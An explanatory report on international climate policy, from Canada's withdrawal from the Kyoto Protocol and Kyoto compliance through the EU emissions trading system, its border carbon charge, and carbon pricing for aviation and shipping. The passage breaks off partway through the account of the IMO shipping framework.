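Harper led a minority government, so the opposition parties could pass laws against his wishes. In June 2007 they passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act, which required the environment minister to publish a yearly plan of measures to ensure Canada met its target. That summer the government published a plan under which Canada would miss the target.

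The environmental group Friends of the Earth took the government to court. In October 2008 the Federal Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the plan was good enough. The judge held that the act left the plan's content to the government, which was accountable for it to Parliament and the public, not the courts. The judge reasoned that Parliament could have said so plainly if it had wanted courts to enforce the target. An appeal failed in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

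The act was also weak because it provided no money to carry out the plan it ordered the government to write. An opposition member had introduced it, and in Canada only the government can propose new spending.

In May 2011 Harper won a majority, and in December his environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the protocol. The treaty allowed this on one year's notice. Daniel Turp, a law professor and former member of Parliament, asked the Federal Court to declare the withdrawal illegal, arguing that the government had ignored the implementation act and not consulted the House of Commons. The court rejected the argument in July 2012, holding that the power to leave treaties belongs to the executive. By then the Conservative majority had repealed the act in a budget bill.

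### What leaving saved

Kent argued that the protocol couldn't work without the US and China, the two largest emitters, and that staying in would cost Canadians 14 billion dollars. That sum was an estimate of what Canada would have to pay other countries for allowances and credits. The protocol had no fines, though people sometimes describe the sum as one.

Morel and Shishlov calculate that Canada was short of 728 million units, so the government must have assumed a price of about $20 each. At the 2014 market price of about 10 cents, the bill would have been $70 million to $80 million. This comparison is a little unfair to Kent, who could not have known in 2011 how far prices would fall. A more realistic price is the roughly €5.30 per allowance that Estonia received when it sold 72.6 million surplus allowances for €388 million. At that price, Canada's shortfall would have cost nearly €4 billion,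 still far less than Kent's figure.

If Canada had stayed in the treaty and bought no emission credits, it would have owed 1.3 × 728 million tonnes, or about 946 million tonnes, which is more than a year of its emissions. But the deduction would have had no effect, because Canada had announced in 2010 that it would not accept a target for the second period and so would have had no allowances to deduct from. Leaving did spare the government a formal finding that it had broken the treaty.

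### Why everyone else complied

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found from the final emissions data that all 36 countries that remained bound by their targets to the end met them. Only nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more than their original limits, and they bought enough allowances or credits to cover the excess. Together the 36 beat their combined target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year.

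Most of that surplus came from the collapse of eastern European economies. The protocol measured emissions against a base year, usually 1990, and factories across the former Soviet bloc had closed between then and 1997. Negotiators knew this but gave these countries allowances for emissions that had already disappeared. Critics called the surplus "hot air". Shishlov and colleagues put it at 2.2 billion tonnes a year.

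The remaining countries would have complied as a group even without the hot air from countries such as Russia and Ukraine, but only narrowly. In their earlier report, Morel and Shishlov found that without both the hot air and the rules on forests and land use, the group would have missed its target by 32 million tonnes. The land-use rules were generous to some countries. Australia, which ratified only in 2007, could add the emissions from its 1990 land clearing to its baseline, which raised its allowances by almost a third of its base-year emissions. Another rule let Iceland leave out about 14 per cent of its emissions because a few industrial plants accounted for so much of such a small country's total.

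Some of the purchased credits were also doubtful. By the start of 2014, projects in developing countries had produced 1.4 billion credits. Joint implementation had produced another 830 million, over 90 per cent of them in Russia and Ukraine, and about three-quarters of these joint implementation credits may not have represented real cuts. A host country had to give up one of its own allowances for each joint implementation credit it issued, so a country with few to spare had a reason to check that projects were genuine. Ukraine had far more allowances than it could use, so it lost nothing by being lenient. France applied much stricter standards than Ukraine did to similar projects at nitric acid plants.

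The US and Canada had also faced some of the deepest cuts in Harrison and Sundstrom's comparison. The countries that remained had a 100 per cent compliance rate, as one would expect if those with the most to lose stay out or withdraw. The American refusal also made compliance cheaper for everyone else, because it left plenty of surplus eastern European allowances that negotiators in 1997 had expected the US to buy.

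Grubb (2016), in *Kyoto Protocol Countries Achieved Full Compliance with Targets*, takes a more favourable view. Emissions in the EU and Japan in 2008–2012 were at least 20 per cent below the central projections made after the protocol's adoption, and compliance cost the EU less than 0.1 per cent of its GDP. Grubb sees this as evidence that legal commitments matter. The best example is Japan, which spent years buying allowances and credits that it needed only because of the treaty. But the comparison with old projections exaggerates the protocol's effect, because they did not include the financial crisis, and developed countries' emissions fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009. The low cost may also mean that the targets required little.

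### Did the protocol reduce emissions?

Measuring the protocol's effect requires estimating what countries with emission limits would have emitted without it, and checking whether they cut emissions or just imported more goods from places without limits. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) studied the second problem using trade among 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They calculated the carbon dioxide released in producing the goods in each trade flow, including emissions from the exporter's own suppliers.

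They first compared 1997–2000, before most countries ratified, with 2004–2007. The carbon in imports grew by an average of about 28 per cent where only the importing country had a Kyoto target, 15 per cent where both countries or neither had one, and 1 per cent where only the exporter had one. One would expect this pattern if production was moving to countries without targets.

But countries that ratified may have differed in many ways, such as having greener voters or faster growth. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore controlled for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year, and for anything constant about a pair of countries, such as the distance between them. After these adjustments, a target increased the carbon a country imported from countries without targets by about 8 per cent, and those imports became about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive. The evidence was strongest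 in at least five of the 12 industries, including metals and paper, while textiles seemed unaffected.

This is good evidence that some leakage occurred, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit was lost, because an 8 per cent rise in imported carbon doesn't mean that 8 per cent of the cuts at home were lost. The data end in 2007, just before the targets applied, and the method treats every ratifying country alike, whether its target was strict or loose. The estimate is also sensitive to how one handles eastern Europe.

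Aichele (2013) studied countries' carbon footprints, the emissions caused by everything a country consumes, wherever it was made, as part of her doctoral thesis. She and Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto targets reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but did not reduce footprints, because imports made up the difference. If that is right, the protocol changed where emissions occurred more than it changed their total.

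Simple totals partly support this. Leaving out the former communist countries, the carbon dioxide from goods consumed in countries with Kyoto targets rose by 5.9 per cent between 1990 and 2011. However, Morel and Shishlov also show that industrial output in the same countries grew by 2.9 per cent between 1990 and 2010 while direct emissions from industry fell by about a fifth, so industry had not simply moved out. The protocol probably cut some emissions, but by much less than the official totals suggest. World emissions rose by about a third between 1990 and 2010, mostly because of growth in countries without targets.

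### The second period

In Doha in December 2012, the parties agreed on new targets for 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused to take one. The 37 countries that accepted targets, mainly EU members, produced less than 15 per cent of world emissions. They promised to cut their combined emissions to 18 per cent below the base year.

The hot air remained a problem, because countries could carry up to 7 billion tonnes of unused allowances into the new period. Morel and Shishlov calculated that using all of them would have reduced the promised cut to 10 or 11 per cent. The Doha rules did prevent more hot air by limiting each country's new allowances to its average emissions in 2008–2010. Ukraine had offered a target of 24 per cent below 1990, which would have let its emissions grow by 81 per cent from their recent level, but the rules limited its allowances to 58 per cent below 1990.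 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan objected and warned that they might not take part.

The Doha Amendment could take effect only after 144 countries had accepted it. It reached that number in October 2020 and entered into force on 31 December, the last day of the period it covered.

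## The EU emissions trading system and the hope of a global carbon market

The European Union opened a market in emission permits in 2005, partly to help its members meet their Kyoto targets. The EU emissions trading system (EU ETS) caps the combined emissions of thousands of power stations and factories, and plants that emit more than their permits allow pay a fine. In January 2009 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set out a plan to join the EU ETS with similar systems to form one carbon market by 2015 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That market doesn't exist, and by mid-2026 the EU had linked its system only with Switzerland's. It had also begun charging importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods.

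### How the system works

The system covers power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe, which produce around 40 per cent of the EU's emissions, according to *Q&A*, Dwyer's (2026) guide for the climate news site Carbon Brief. It applies in the 27 member states and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A factory must take part if its boilers and furnaces have a capacity of 20 megawatts or more, and industries such as steel and cement have their own size thresholds.

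The EU caps the number of allowances it issues each year. Each allowance covers one tonne of emissions. The cap fell by about 1.7 per cent a year until 2020 and then by 2.2 per cent. It now falls by 4.3 per cent a year, and from 2028 it will fall by 4.4 per cent. These are percentages of a fixed baseline, so at a given rate the cap shrinks by the same number of tonnes each year. Under current law it would reach zero in about 2039.

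Companies buy about 57 per cent of the allowances at auction. The auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025 (Silva, 2026, *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%*), and most of the money goes to national governments. The EU gives away the other 43 per cent, mainly to factories with foreign competitors, to discourage them from moving production abroad.

A factory's free allowances depend on a benchmark that the Commission bases on the most efficient 10 per cent of plants in each industry, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU Emissions Trading System updates to reward most efficient industrial firms* (2026). A plant that emits more than the benchmark has to buy allowances for the difference. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation* estimates that free allowances will cover an average of about 75 per cent of industry's emissions between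 2026 and 2030. If factories' claims exceed the free share of the cap, a correction factor limits the total, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

Each operator monitors its emissions under a plan that a national authority has approved, and an independent verifier checks the yearly total. The operator must then surrender one allowance for every tonne. If it falls short, it pays a fine of €100 for each tonne not covered. The fine was €40 in the first three years (Bayer and Aklin, 2020, *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*). An operator that pays the fine still owes the missing allowances the following year. A cement works can leave the EU ETS only by closing or moving abroad, whereas Canada escaped a similar obligation under Kyoto by leaving the treaty.

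An example with two plants illustrates what trading adds. Each emits 100,000 tonnes a year, but Plant A can cut its emissions for €30 a tonne and Plant B for €90. Their combined cap is 160,000 tonnes, and each gets 80,000 free allowances. Without trading, each must cut 20,000 tonnes. If they can trade, A cuts 40,000 tonnes and sells its 20,000 spare allowances to B for between €30 and €90 each, say €60.

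| | Cost without trading | Cost with trading at €60 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A | €0.6 million | €1.2 million for cuts, less €1.2 million from sales = 0 |
| Plant B | €1.8 million | €1.2 million for allowances |
| Both | €2.4 million | €1.2 million |

Emissions are 160,000 tonnes either way, but the cuts cost half as much. If the government had auctioned all the allowances at €60, the plants would have paid it €9.6 million and made the same cuts. Emitting a tonne costs Plant A €60 whether it has to buy an allowance or gives up the chance to sell one. In principle, free allowances can therefore protect a company's profits without removing its reason to cut emissions.

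### The price from 2005 to 2026

At first the cap was the sum of national caps. Each government listed its plants and their allowances in a plan that the Commission had to approve. Nobody had reliable figures for past emissions, and companies had a reason to exaggerate theirs. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, about 12,000 plants received allowances for roughly 2.2 billion tonnes a year.

The price of an allowance climbed above €30 and then halved in April 2006, when emissions data showed that the plants had more than they needed. Companies could not carry allowances over into 2008, so spare ones would soon be useless. By the end of 2007 the price was practically zero.

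Allowances for the second phase, which matched Kyoto's target period of 2008 to 2012, were worth about €30 in 2008. Then the financial crisis cut industrial output, and the price stayed between €8 and €15 for the rest of the phase. It later fell to about €5. Companies' use of cheap credits from Kyoto's projects in developing countries also lowered the price, as did government subsidies for renewable energy. Subsidies have this effect because the cap is fixed. A new wind farm lets power stations burn less coal, but leaves them with spare allowances that somebody else can use.

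The EU responded by taking more control of supply. In 2013 a single EU-wide cap replaced the national ones. The Commission then postponed the auction of 900 million allowances, and in 2019 the EU started the market stability reserve. When too many allowances are in circulation, the EU auctions fewer and puts the difference in the reserve. When they are scarce, it releases some. The EU also began to cancel allowances in the reserve above a certain number, although in 2026 the Commission proposed to stop this, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. The price of an allowance rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80.

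*Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), by the EU's financial market regulator, ESMA, records a 29 per cent fall in prices over three months in early 2026. An allowance cost €72.85 on 10 April, according to S&P Global's *European carbon prices hover near Eur73/mt as policy jitters ease* (2026), and RiEnergia describes a recovery over the summer. Politics affected both movements more than any shortage did. The market still had a surplus of about 1.02 billion allowances in 2025, according to Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*.

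The political dispute was over how fast the cap should fall. In March 2026 ten governments, including those of Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the system an "existential risk" for key industries, and Italy had already asked for its suspension. In July the Commission proposed to slow the decline of the cap to 3.7 per cent a year from 2031 and 1.7 per cent from 2036, so that companies would still receive new allowances in the 2040s. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) argues that the current rate would go further than is needed to meet the EU's target of a 90 per cent cut by 2040. The environmental group WWF estimates that the change would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions.

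The proposal would also halve the rate at which the reserve absorbs surplus allowances, from 24 to 12 per cent. In October the EU agreed to enlarge the reserve to up to 700 million allowances to contain sudden price rises, according to Arantxa G.'s *Mercado de carbono europeo* (2026). A compromise leaked in November offered industry concessions on free allowances and foreign credits, as Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reports. Six days later, Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026) reported that eight governments had warned against further delays to the market's expansion. The EU plans a second market, for fuel used in transport and buildings, from 2028.

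### Did it cut emissions?

Emissions from the sectors in the system have fallen by about half since 2005, according to Commission figures reported in *EU carbon market cuts emissions more* in The Brussels Times. But a recession, cheaper renewables and the decline of heavy industry would have reduced them even without the system.

Bayer and Aklin separated the system's effect from these other causes by using the sectors it did not cover. With data for 25 countries, they modelled how emissions in covered and uncovered sectors had moved together since 1990, allowing for economic growth. They then used emissions from the uncovered sectors after the market opened to predict what the covered sectors would have emitted without it. Between 2008 and 2016, covered emissions were 11.5 per cent lower than predicted (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 16.9 per cent). That is about 1.2 billion tonnes,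 or 3.8 per cent of the EU's total emissions over the period.

Bayer and Aklin argue that a price of €5 could have this much effect because companies looked ahead. A power station lasts for decades, and the EU had shown that it intended to make carbon expensive eventually. The weak point in their method is that covered and uncovered sectors differ so much. Governments were subsidising wind and solar power in these years, which replaced coal and gas in electricity generation but didn't cut emissions from lorries, so the subsidies could have caused some of the cuts that Bayer and Aklin attribute to the market. The results were similar when they controlled for renewable electricity, which makes this less of a concern, though it's hard to separate the effects of the two policies completely.

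Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, avoided much of this problem by comparing individual French manufacturers. Whether a firm is regulated depends on the size of each plant, not the firm's total capacity. A firm with one 25-megawatt plant and one 5-megawatt plant is in the system, but a firm with two 15-megawatt plants is not. The researchers paired 149 regulated firms with unregulated firms in the same industry that had similar emissions, output and energy use in 2000, then compared the changes in emissions within each pair.

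The two groups' emissions moved together until 2005, when those of the regulated firms dropped sharply. In the first phase, the regulated firms' emissions were 14 per cent lower than their partners' trend implied, and in the second phase they were 16 per cent lower. The regulated firms did not lose output or jobs, or import more carbon-intensive supplies. They seem to have invested in cleaner equipment. Earlier work by Aichele and Felbermayr had suggested that Kyoto targets pushed some emissions abroad, but the French data show no sign of that.

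This is stronger evidence than a comparison of whole sectors, but the regulated firms still emitted about two and a half times as much carbon dioxide as the firms they were matched with. Colmer and colleagues note that similar studies found cuts in Norway but not in Germany. The data end in 2012, when manufacturers got most of their allowances free. A factory that receives allowances for keeping its production in Europe has little reason to leave, so the French results don't show how much production would move if the free allowances ended.

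*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to help screen 16,748 studies of carbon pricing. It kept 80 that estimated a policy's effect after the fact, covering 21 carbon taxes and trading systems. It found that introducing a carbon price cut emissions by 10.4 per cent on average, and by 7.3 per cent in the EU ETS (confidence interval 4.0 to 10.5 per cent).

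Journals prefer striking results, so the published average is probably too high. When the reviewers kept only the estimates with enough statistical power, about 30 per cent of the total, the average fell to 6.8 per cent. They judged that 46 per cent of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but removing those barely changed the average. Differences in the carbon price did not explain why some policies worked better than others. The price may still matter, since nearly all the studies measured the effect of introducing a carbon price, and only nine measured how emissions respond as the price changes.

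The system probably cut covered emissions by about a tenth in its first decade, when prices were far below today's. Most of the fall in emissions in those years would have happened without it. Its effect is likely to be larger at €70 or €80 a tonne, but these studies mostly cover the years before prices reached that level.

### Why the market did not become global

The Commission hoped to link the rich countries' systems first, then bring in the larger developing economies by 2020. Linked systems accept each other's allowances, which saves money because a country where cuts are expensive can pay for cheaper ones elsewhere. The plan relied on a national carbon market in the US, which Congress never created.

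Australia came closest to a large link with the EU system. In 2012 its government and the European Commission agreed that Australian companies could use European allowances from July 2015, and that trade would run both ways by 2018. Australia gave up its planned minimum price to make the deal possible. But the opposition, which had campaigned against what it called a carbon tax, won the 2013 election and repealed the carbon pricing law in July 2014, a year before the link was due to start.

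The Swiss link has worked since 2020, but the Swiss system covers only about 11 per cent of a small country's emissions. Britain used to belong to the EU ETS and set up its own system after leaving the EU. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to work towards a link, on the understanding that the UK's cap would be at least as strict as the EU's. They were still negotiating in July 2026, according to Dwyer.

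These partners already had caps. Linking makes existing caps cheaper to meet, but it can't create one in a country whose government doesn't want it. Linking can also give a government a reason to loosen its cap, as the economist Carsten Helm showed in *International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices* (2003), which treats each country's cap as that country's own choice.

Suppose that the government of country A thinks preventing a tonne of emissions is worth €10, while the government of country B thinks it is worth €60. At first, each issues allowances until its domestic price matches its valuation. Then they link their markets, and the common price settles at €35. One more allowance from A now earns €35 abroad and does harm that A values at only €10, so A gains by issuing more. B gains by issuing fewer, because its companies can replace one missing allowance for €35, less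 than the €60 at which B values the avoided tonne.

Total emissions may therefore rise or fall after a link, depending on which government reacts more. But B's voters would be paying A for allowances that A issued just to sell them. The two governments could prevent this by first fixing their caps in a treaty, but that would require the agreement on limits that they had already failed to reach.

The EU had a version of this problem among its own members. When governments chose their own totals, they were generous to their industries. The Commission cut many of the plans for 2008 to 2012, but Poland and Estonia challenged the cuts in court and won in 2009. The single cap solved the problem because member states had already accepted EU laws and courts that could bind them. Nobody has that authority over the US, China and India. Britain can accept a condition on how strict its cap is because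 it is a neighbour with a much smaller market, but it is hard to imagine China doing the same.

### Carbon pricing without a common cap

Carbon pricing spread, but the markets stayed separate. By 2023 governments had 73 carbon taxes and trading systems in place, according to Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues. These included a carbon tax in British Columbia, trading systems in California and South Korea, and a regional market for power stations in the north-eastern US.

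China began testing emissions trading in several cities and provinces in 2013, and 35 of the 80 evaluations in the review are about these pilots. The review found that the pilots cut emissions by an average of 13.1 per cent, more than it found for the EU, although average prices were mostly below $10 a tonne. The national market opened for power stations in July 2021 and soon covered more emissions than the EU's. In 2025 the government extended it to steel, cement and aluminium.

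But China's market has not had a fixed cap like the EU's. A power station receives allowances in proportion to the electricity it generates, so it gains by producing each unit more cleanly, and the total number of allowances grows if output grows. The government has said it will move towards absolute caps later this decade. EU law allows links only with systems that have absolute caps. If the EU linked with a market where extra output brings extra allowances, European companies could buy allowances from a supply with no fixed limit.

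### The carbon border charge

As carbon prices rose in Europe, concern grew that factories would move to countries without a carbon price. The EU responded with the carbon border adjustment mechanism, a charge on certain imports based on the carbon dioxide released in making them. It has been in force since the start of 2026 and covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates at a price that follows the price of EU allowances. If the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, the importer can deduct it.

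Suppose making a tonne of steel abroad releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and an EU allowance costs €70. When the charge applies in full, the importer owes €140. If the exporting country has a carbon price of €20, the importer owes €100, and the exporter's government collects the other €40. A government whose companies will have to pay anyway has some reason to collect the money itself. The charge thus puts pressure on other countries without needing their agreement.

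The pressure is weak at first. The EU charges importers only for the share of emissions for which its own factories no longer get free allowances, and it is phasing those allowances out. Under current law they end in 2034 for these goods. The Commission's July 2026 proposal would extend them to 2038, which would relieve foreign producers as well as European ones.

Even the full charge applies only to what a country sells to the EU. If a country exports 5 per cent of its steel there, a carbon price on all its steel is a costly way to keep the revenue from that 5 per cent. Its steelmakers could also send their cleanest steel to the EU and sell the rest elsewhere, which would reduce the charge without reducing emissions.

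### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-member countries, whatever their carbon content. The tariff is meant to make staying out more expensive than joining, so it doesn't need to match the emissions from any particular product.

In the earlier example of ten equal countries, a cut costs the country that makes it 5 units and gives every country 1. With *k* members in the club, a country gets *k* if it stays out and *k* − 4 if it joins and cuts. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 1 unit, the outsider gets *k* − *k* = 0, so it gains by joining once the club has more than four members. When nine countries are in, the tenth can have 0 outside or 5 inside. All ten therefore stay in, whereas only six stayed in the treaty without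 tariffs. A club of two would attract nobody, since a third country would get −2 by joining, so somebody has to bring several large economies together at the start.

Nordhaus ran a more realistic version with 15 countries and regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club with a substantial carbon price was stable. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough for broad participation. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in, because cutting emissions then cost many regions more than the lost trade. The EU price in April 2026 was about $85, close to the level at which the 10 per cent tariff fell short.

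In the model, a large economy can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. The members would therefore be willing to carry out the threat, despite Barrett's point that penalties often hurt the countries imposing them. This works only if outsiders don't retaliate, and they probably would. A uniform tariff on outsiders also conflicts with current trade rules, and Nordhaus wanted governments to amend them to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. The amendment would need the agreement of many of the countries the tariff was meant to put pressure on.

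No government has tried the idea in this form. Germany and the other G7 members launched a Climate Club in 2022, but it imposes no tariffs. The EU's border charge is closer to the idea, though much narrower.

### The response abroad

Several trading partners have adopted or extended carbon prices since the Commission proposed the border charge on 14 July 2021. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a trading system, and Turkish officials have linked the plan to the charge. India adopted rules for a carbon credit market in 2023. China extended its carbon price in 2025 to three of the industries covered by the EU charge.

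Turkey is the most convincing of these examples, because it depends heavily on the European market. The charge can't explain why China began, because China's national market opened only two days after the Commission published its proposal and followed eight years of regional trials. The charge may have influenced which industries China added next, although steel and cement were obvious candidates anyway because they emit so much there. The Indian and Chinese systems also limit emissions per unit of output rather than total emissions, so a border charge may lead a government to price carbon without capping the total.

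India and China have objected to the charge. In April 2021, before the formal proposal, their ministers joined those of Brazil and South Africa in calling such measures discriminatory and contrary to "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that rich countries should do more. Under the UNFCCC, climate measures, including unilateral ones, should not be a disguised restriction on trade. Russia brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization in 2025. The EU had earlier met similar resistance when it tried to make foreign airlines buy allowances.

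The EU replies that it treats everyone alike, since a steelmaker in India pays the same price for its carbon as one in Germany. That is a reasonable defence under trade law, at least once the free allowances have gone, but India objects to equal treatment itself, because the charge makes a poorer country's exporters pay a European price. The EU could meet part of this objection by returning the revenue to poorer countries for cleaner industry, and their exporters would still have the same reason to cut emissions. The Commission has instead proposed to put most of the revenue into the EU's own budget.

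## Carbon charges on international aviation and shipping

Aircraft and ships on international routes burn much of their fuel outside any country's territory. The Kyoto Protocol's national targets did not cover emissions from these routes. Its parties agreed to deal with them through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Neither agency had put a price on carbon by 2008, when the EU decided to charge airlines itself.

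### The EU's rule for foreign airlines

A 2008 directive brought aviation into the EU emissions trading system from January 2012. Airlines of every nationality had to surrender allowances for each flight into or out of an EU airport. For a flight from Los Angeles to London, the airline owed allowances for the whole journey, including the part over California. Airlines received most of their allowances free at first, so the early cost was small. But an airline that refused to take part faced fines and, as a last resort, a ban from European airports.

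American airlines and their trade association challenged the rule in a British court, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice. They argued that the EU had no right to regulate emissions over other countries and the high seas. The court ruled against them in December 2011. It reasoned that the rule applied only to aircraft using EU airports, and that the EU could require allowances for the whole flight as a condition of that use. It also held that the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs civil aviation, did not bind the EU, because the EU itself had never joined.

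The ruling settled the matter in EU law, but foreign governments still objected. In February 2012 China barred its airlines from taking part without official permission, and it held up orders for Airbus aircraft. India told its airlines not to send emissions data. Russia hosted a meeting where more than 20 governments listed possible countermeasures, such as extra charges on European airlines.

The US Congress passed a law that required the transportation secretary to forbid American airlines to comply with the European rule if a ban was in the public interest. Under a ban, an airline could have had to break either European or American law. President Obama signed the law in late November 2012, two weeks after the European Commission had proposed suspending the rule for flights between Europe and the rest of the world.

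Aviation is bilateral, like the steel trade in Barrett's example, so the EU could shut its airports to Chinese airlines. But China could shut its airports to European airlines and stop buying European aircraft.

The suspension, known as "stop the clock", kept flights within Europe in the system and gave ICAO time to agree a global measure. Brazzola (2026), in *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*, attributes the suspension mainly to pressure from China and the US. The EU has extended it several times, most recently to 31 December 2026.

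### CORSIA

In October 2016 ICAO adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, or CORSIA. It requires airlines to offset emissions above a baseline by buying credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, but it does not limit how much they emit. The baseline was originally the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions, which would have been very strict because the pandemic grounded most aircraft in 2020. ICAO therefore dropped 2020 and used the full 2019 level for 2021 to 2023. Airlines had nothing to offset for those years because traffic had not recovered. The baseline is now 85 per cent of 2019 emissions.

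CORSIA covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part. According to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter June 2026* (2026), the number of states volunteering rose from 88 in 2021 to 130 in 2026. China, India, Brazil and Russia are not among them, so the scheme covers only about 60 per cent of emissions from international flights. Participation is mandatory from 2027 to 2035 for most countries with a substantial aviation industry. ICAO has no power to fine an airline and relies on each government to make its own airlines pay.

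Suppose that airlines on the covered routes emit 100 million tonnes in a year and the baseline is 85 million. The excess is 15 per cent of total emissions, so each airline must offset 15 per cent of its own, even if it has been shrinking. (From 2033 the calculation will also give a small weight to each airline's own growth.) An airline that emits 1 million tonnes must buy 150,000 credits. Brazzola reports credit prices of about $10 to $22. At $15 each, the credits would cost $2.25 million. If the same emissions came from flights within Europe, the airline would need 1 million allowances, which would cost €75 million at €75 each.

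The reward for cutting emissions differs just as much. An airline that cuts a tonne of carbon dioxide by burning less fuel saves the price of a €75 allowance in the EU system, but only about 15 per cent of the price of a $15 credit under CORSIA. Brazzola points out that credits are always cheaper than paying extra for sustainable fuel.

Offsetting could still help the climate if each credit represented a real cut, because total emissions minus the offsets would then stay at the baseline. But many of the credits countries bought under Kyoto were doubtful, and Brazzola notes that the quality of many CORSIA credits is also disputed. The EU's cap doesn't require anyone to estimate what a distant project would have emitted without the money.

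### The EU's assessment of 2026

EU law required the Commission to assess by July 2026 whether CORSIA was consistent with the Paris Agreement and whether participating countries accounted for at least 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. If CORSIA failed, the Commission had to propose extending the EU emissions trading system to flights leaving Europe, "as appropriate", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*.

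On 17 July the Commission concluded that ICAO had not yet strengthened CORSIA enough. But it proposed to charge only for departing flights that land within 5,000 km of Frankfurt, and only from 2029. Airlines would need allowances for flights to Istanbul and Dubai, but not for those to New York, Beijing or Delhi. They could deduct what they had paid under CORSIA. The Commission would reassess CORSIA in 2032 and could then return to charging mainly for flights within Europe or consider including all departures.

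A full extension to departing flights would have added about 80 million tonnes a year, by Brazzola's figures. The campaign group Transport & Environment estimates that the proposal would add about 21 million, as GreenAir News reports. The group calculates in *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* that the share of departing flights' emissions subject to a carbon price would rise from 44 to about 59 per cent.

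The 5,000 km limit makes little sense as climate policy, because it exempts the longest flights, which emit the most. It does have a commercial purpose, since European airlines complain that climate charges push passengers flying to Asia to change planes in Istanbul or Dubai. But that doesn't explain why a direct flight to New York should be exempt. Transport & Environment says that leaving out American and Chinese airports reduces the risk of retaliation, and accepts the proposal as a first step. Another campaign group, Opportunity Green, told GreenAir News that the Commission had "given in to bullies".

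Even this cautious proposal met resistance. The US Department of Transportation said it was "deeply concerned", although the proposal exempts flights to the US. At an ICAO meeting in November 2026, Saudi Arabia, supported by Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, pressed for CORSIA to be the only scheme for international flights (Lampert, 2026, *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency*). Several European countries disagreed. The EU is also divided. Some of its members defended the existing split between the two systems in a paper to the Council of the EU (2026).

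The proposal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. It would keep the current exemption through 2027 and 2028, according to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026). In a letter published by AvioNews, the aviation industry warned that the system would expand automatically if the exemption lapsed while negotiations continued, and predicted a stronger backlash than in 2012.

### The Net-Zero Framework for shipping

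Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net-zero emissions from international shipping by or around 2050, and in April 2025 they approved draft rules for reaching it, called the Net-Zero Framework.

The framework would amend an existing treaty on pollution from ships and apply to large ships under any flag. Ports already inspect foreign ships under that treaty and can detain those that break its rules. A shipowner therefore could not escape the charge by registering a ship in a country that rejected it, if the ship called at ports in countries that enforced it. Kyoto could not be enforced this way because it set limits for whole countries.

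The rules set two targets for a ship's emissions per unit of fuel energy, including emissions from producing the fuel. In 2028 the easier target would be 4 per cent below the 2008 average and the stricter one 17 per cent below. A ship that missed a target would have to buy "remedial units", at $380 for each tonne of emissions above the easier target and $100 for each tonne between the two.

A ship that would emit 10,000 tonnes a year if its fuel matched the 2008 average could emit up to 9,600 tonnes under the easier target and 8,300 under the stricter one.

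| Fuel used | Emissions (tonnes) | Charge in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the 2008 average | 10,000 | 400 × $380 + 1,300 × $100 = $282,000 |
| 10% cleaner | 9,000 | 700 × $100 = $70,000 |
| 17% cleaner | 8,300 | none |

The first ship would pay about $28 per tonne emitted, far less than the EU price but much more than airlines pay in the CORSIA example. Its bill would grow as the targets tightened each year. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries reduce their shipping emissions. Like CORSIA, the framework does not cap emissions. A ship could sail twice as far on the same type of fuel, as long as it paid for twice the emissions.

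### From approval to deadlock

The IMO approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Several Pacific island states abstained because they wanted a flat levy on all emissions. The US had already left the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any charge on its ships.

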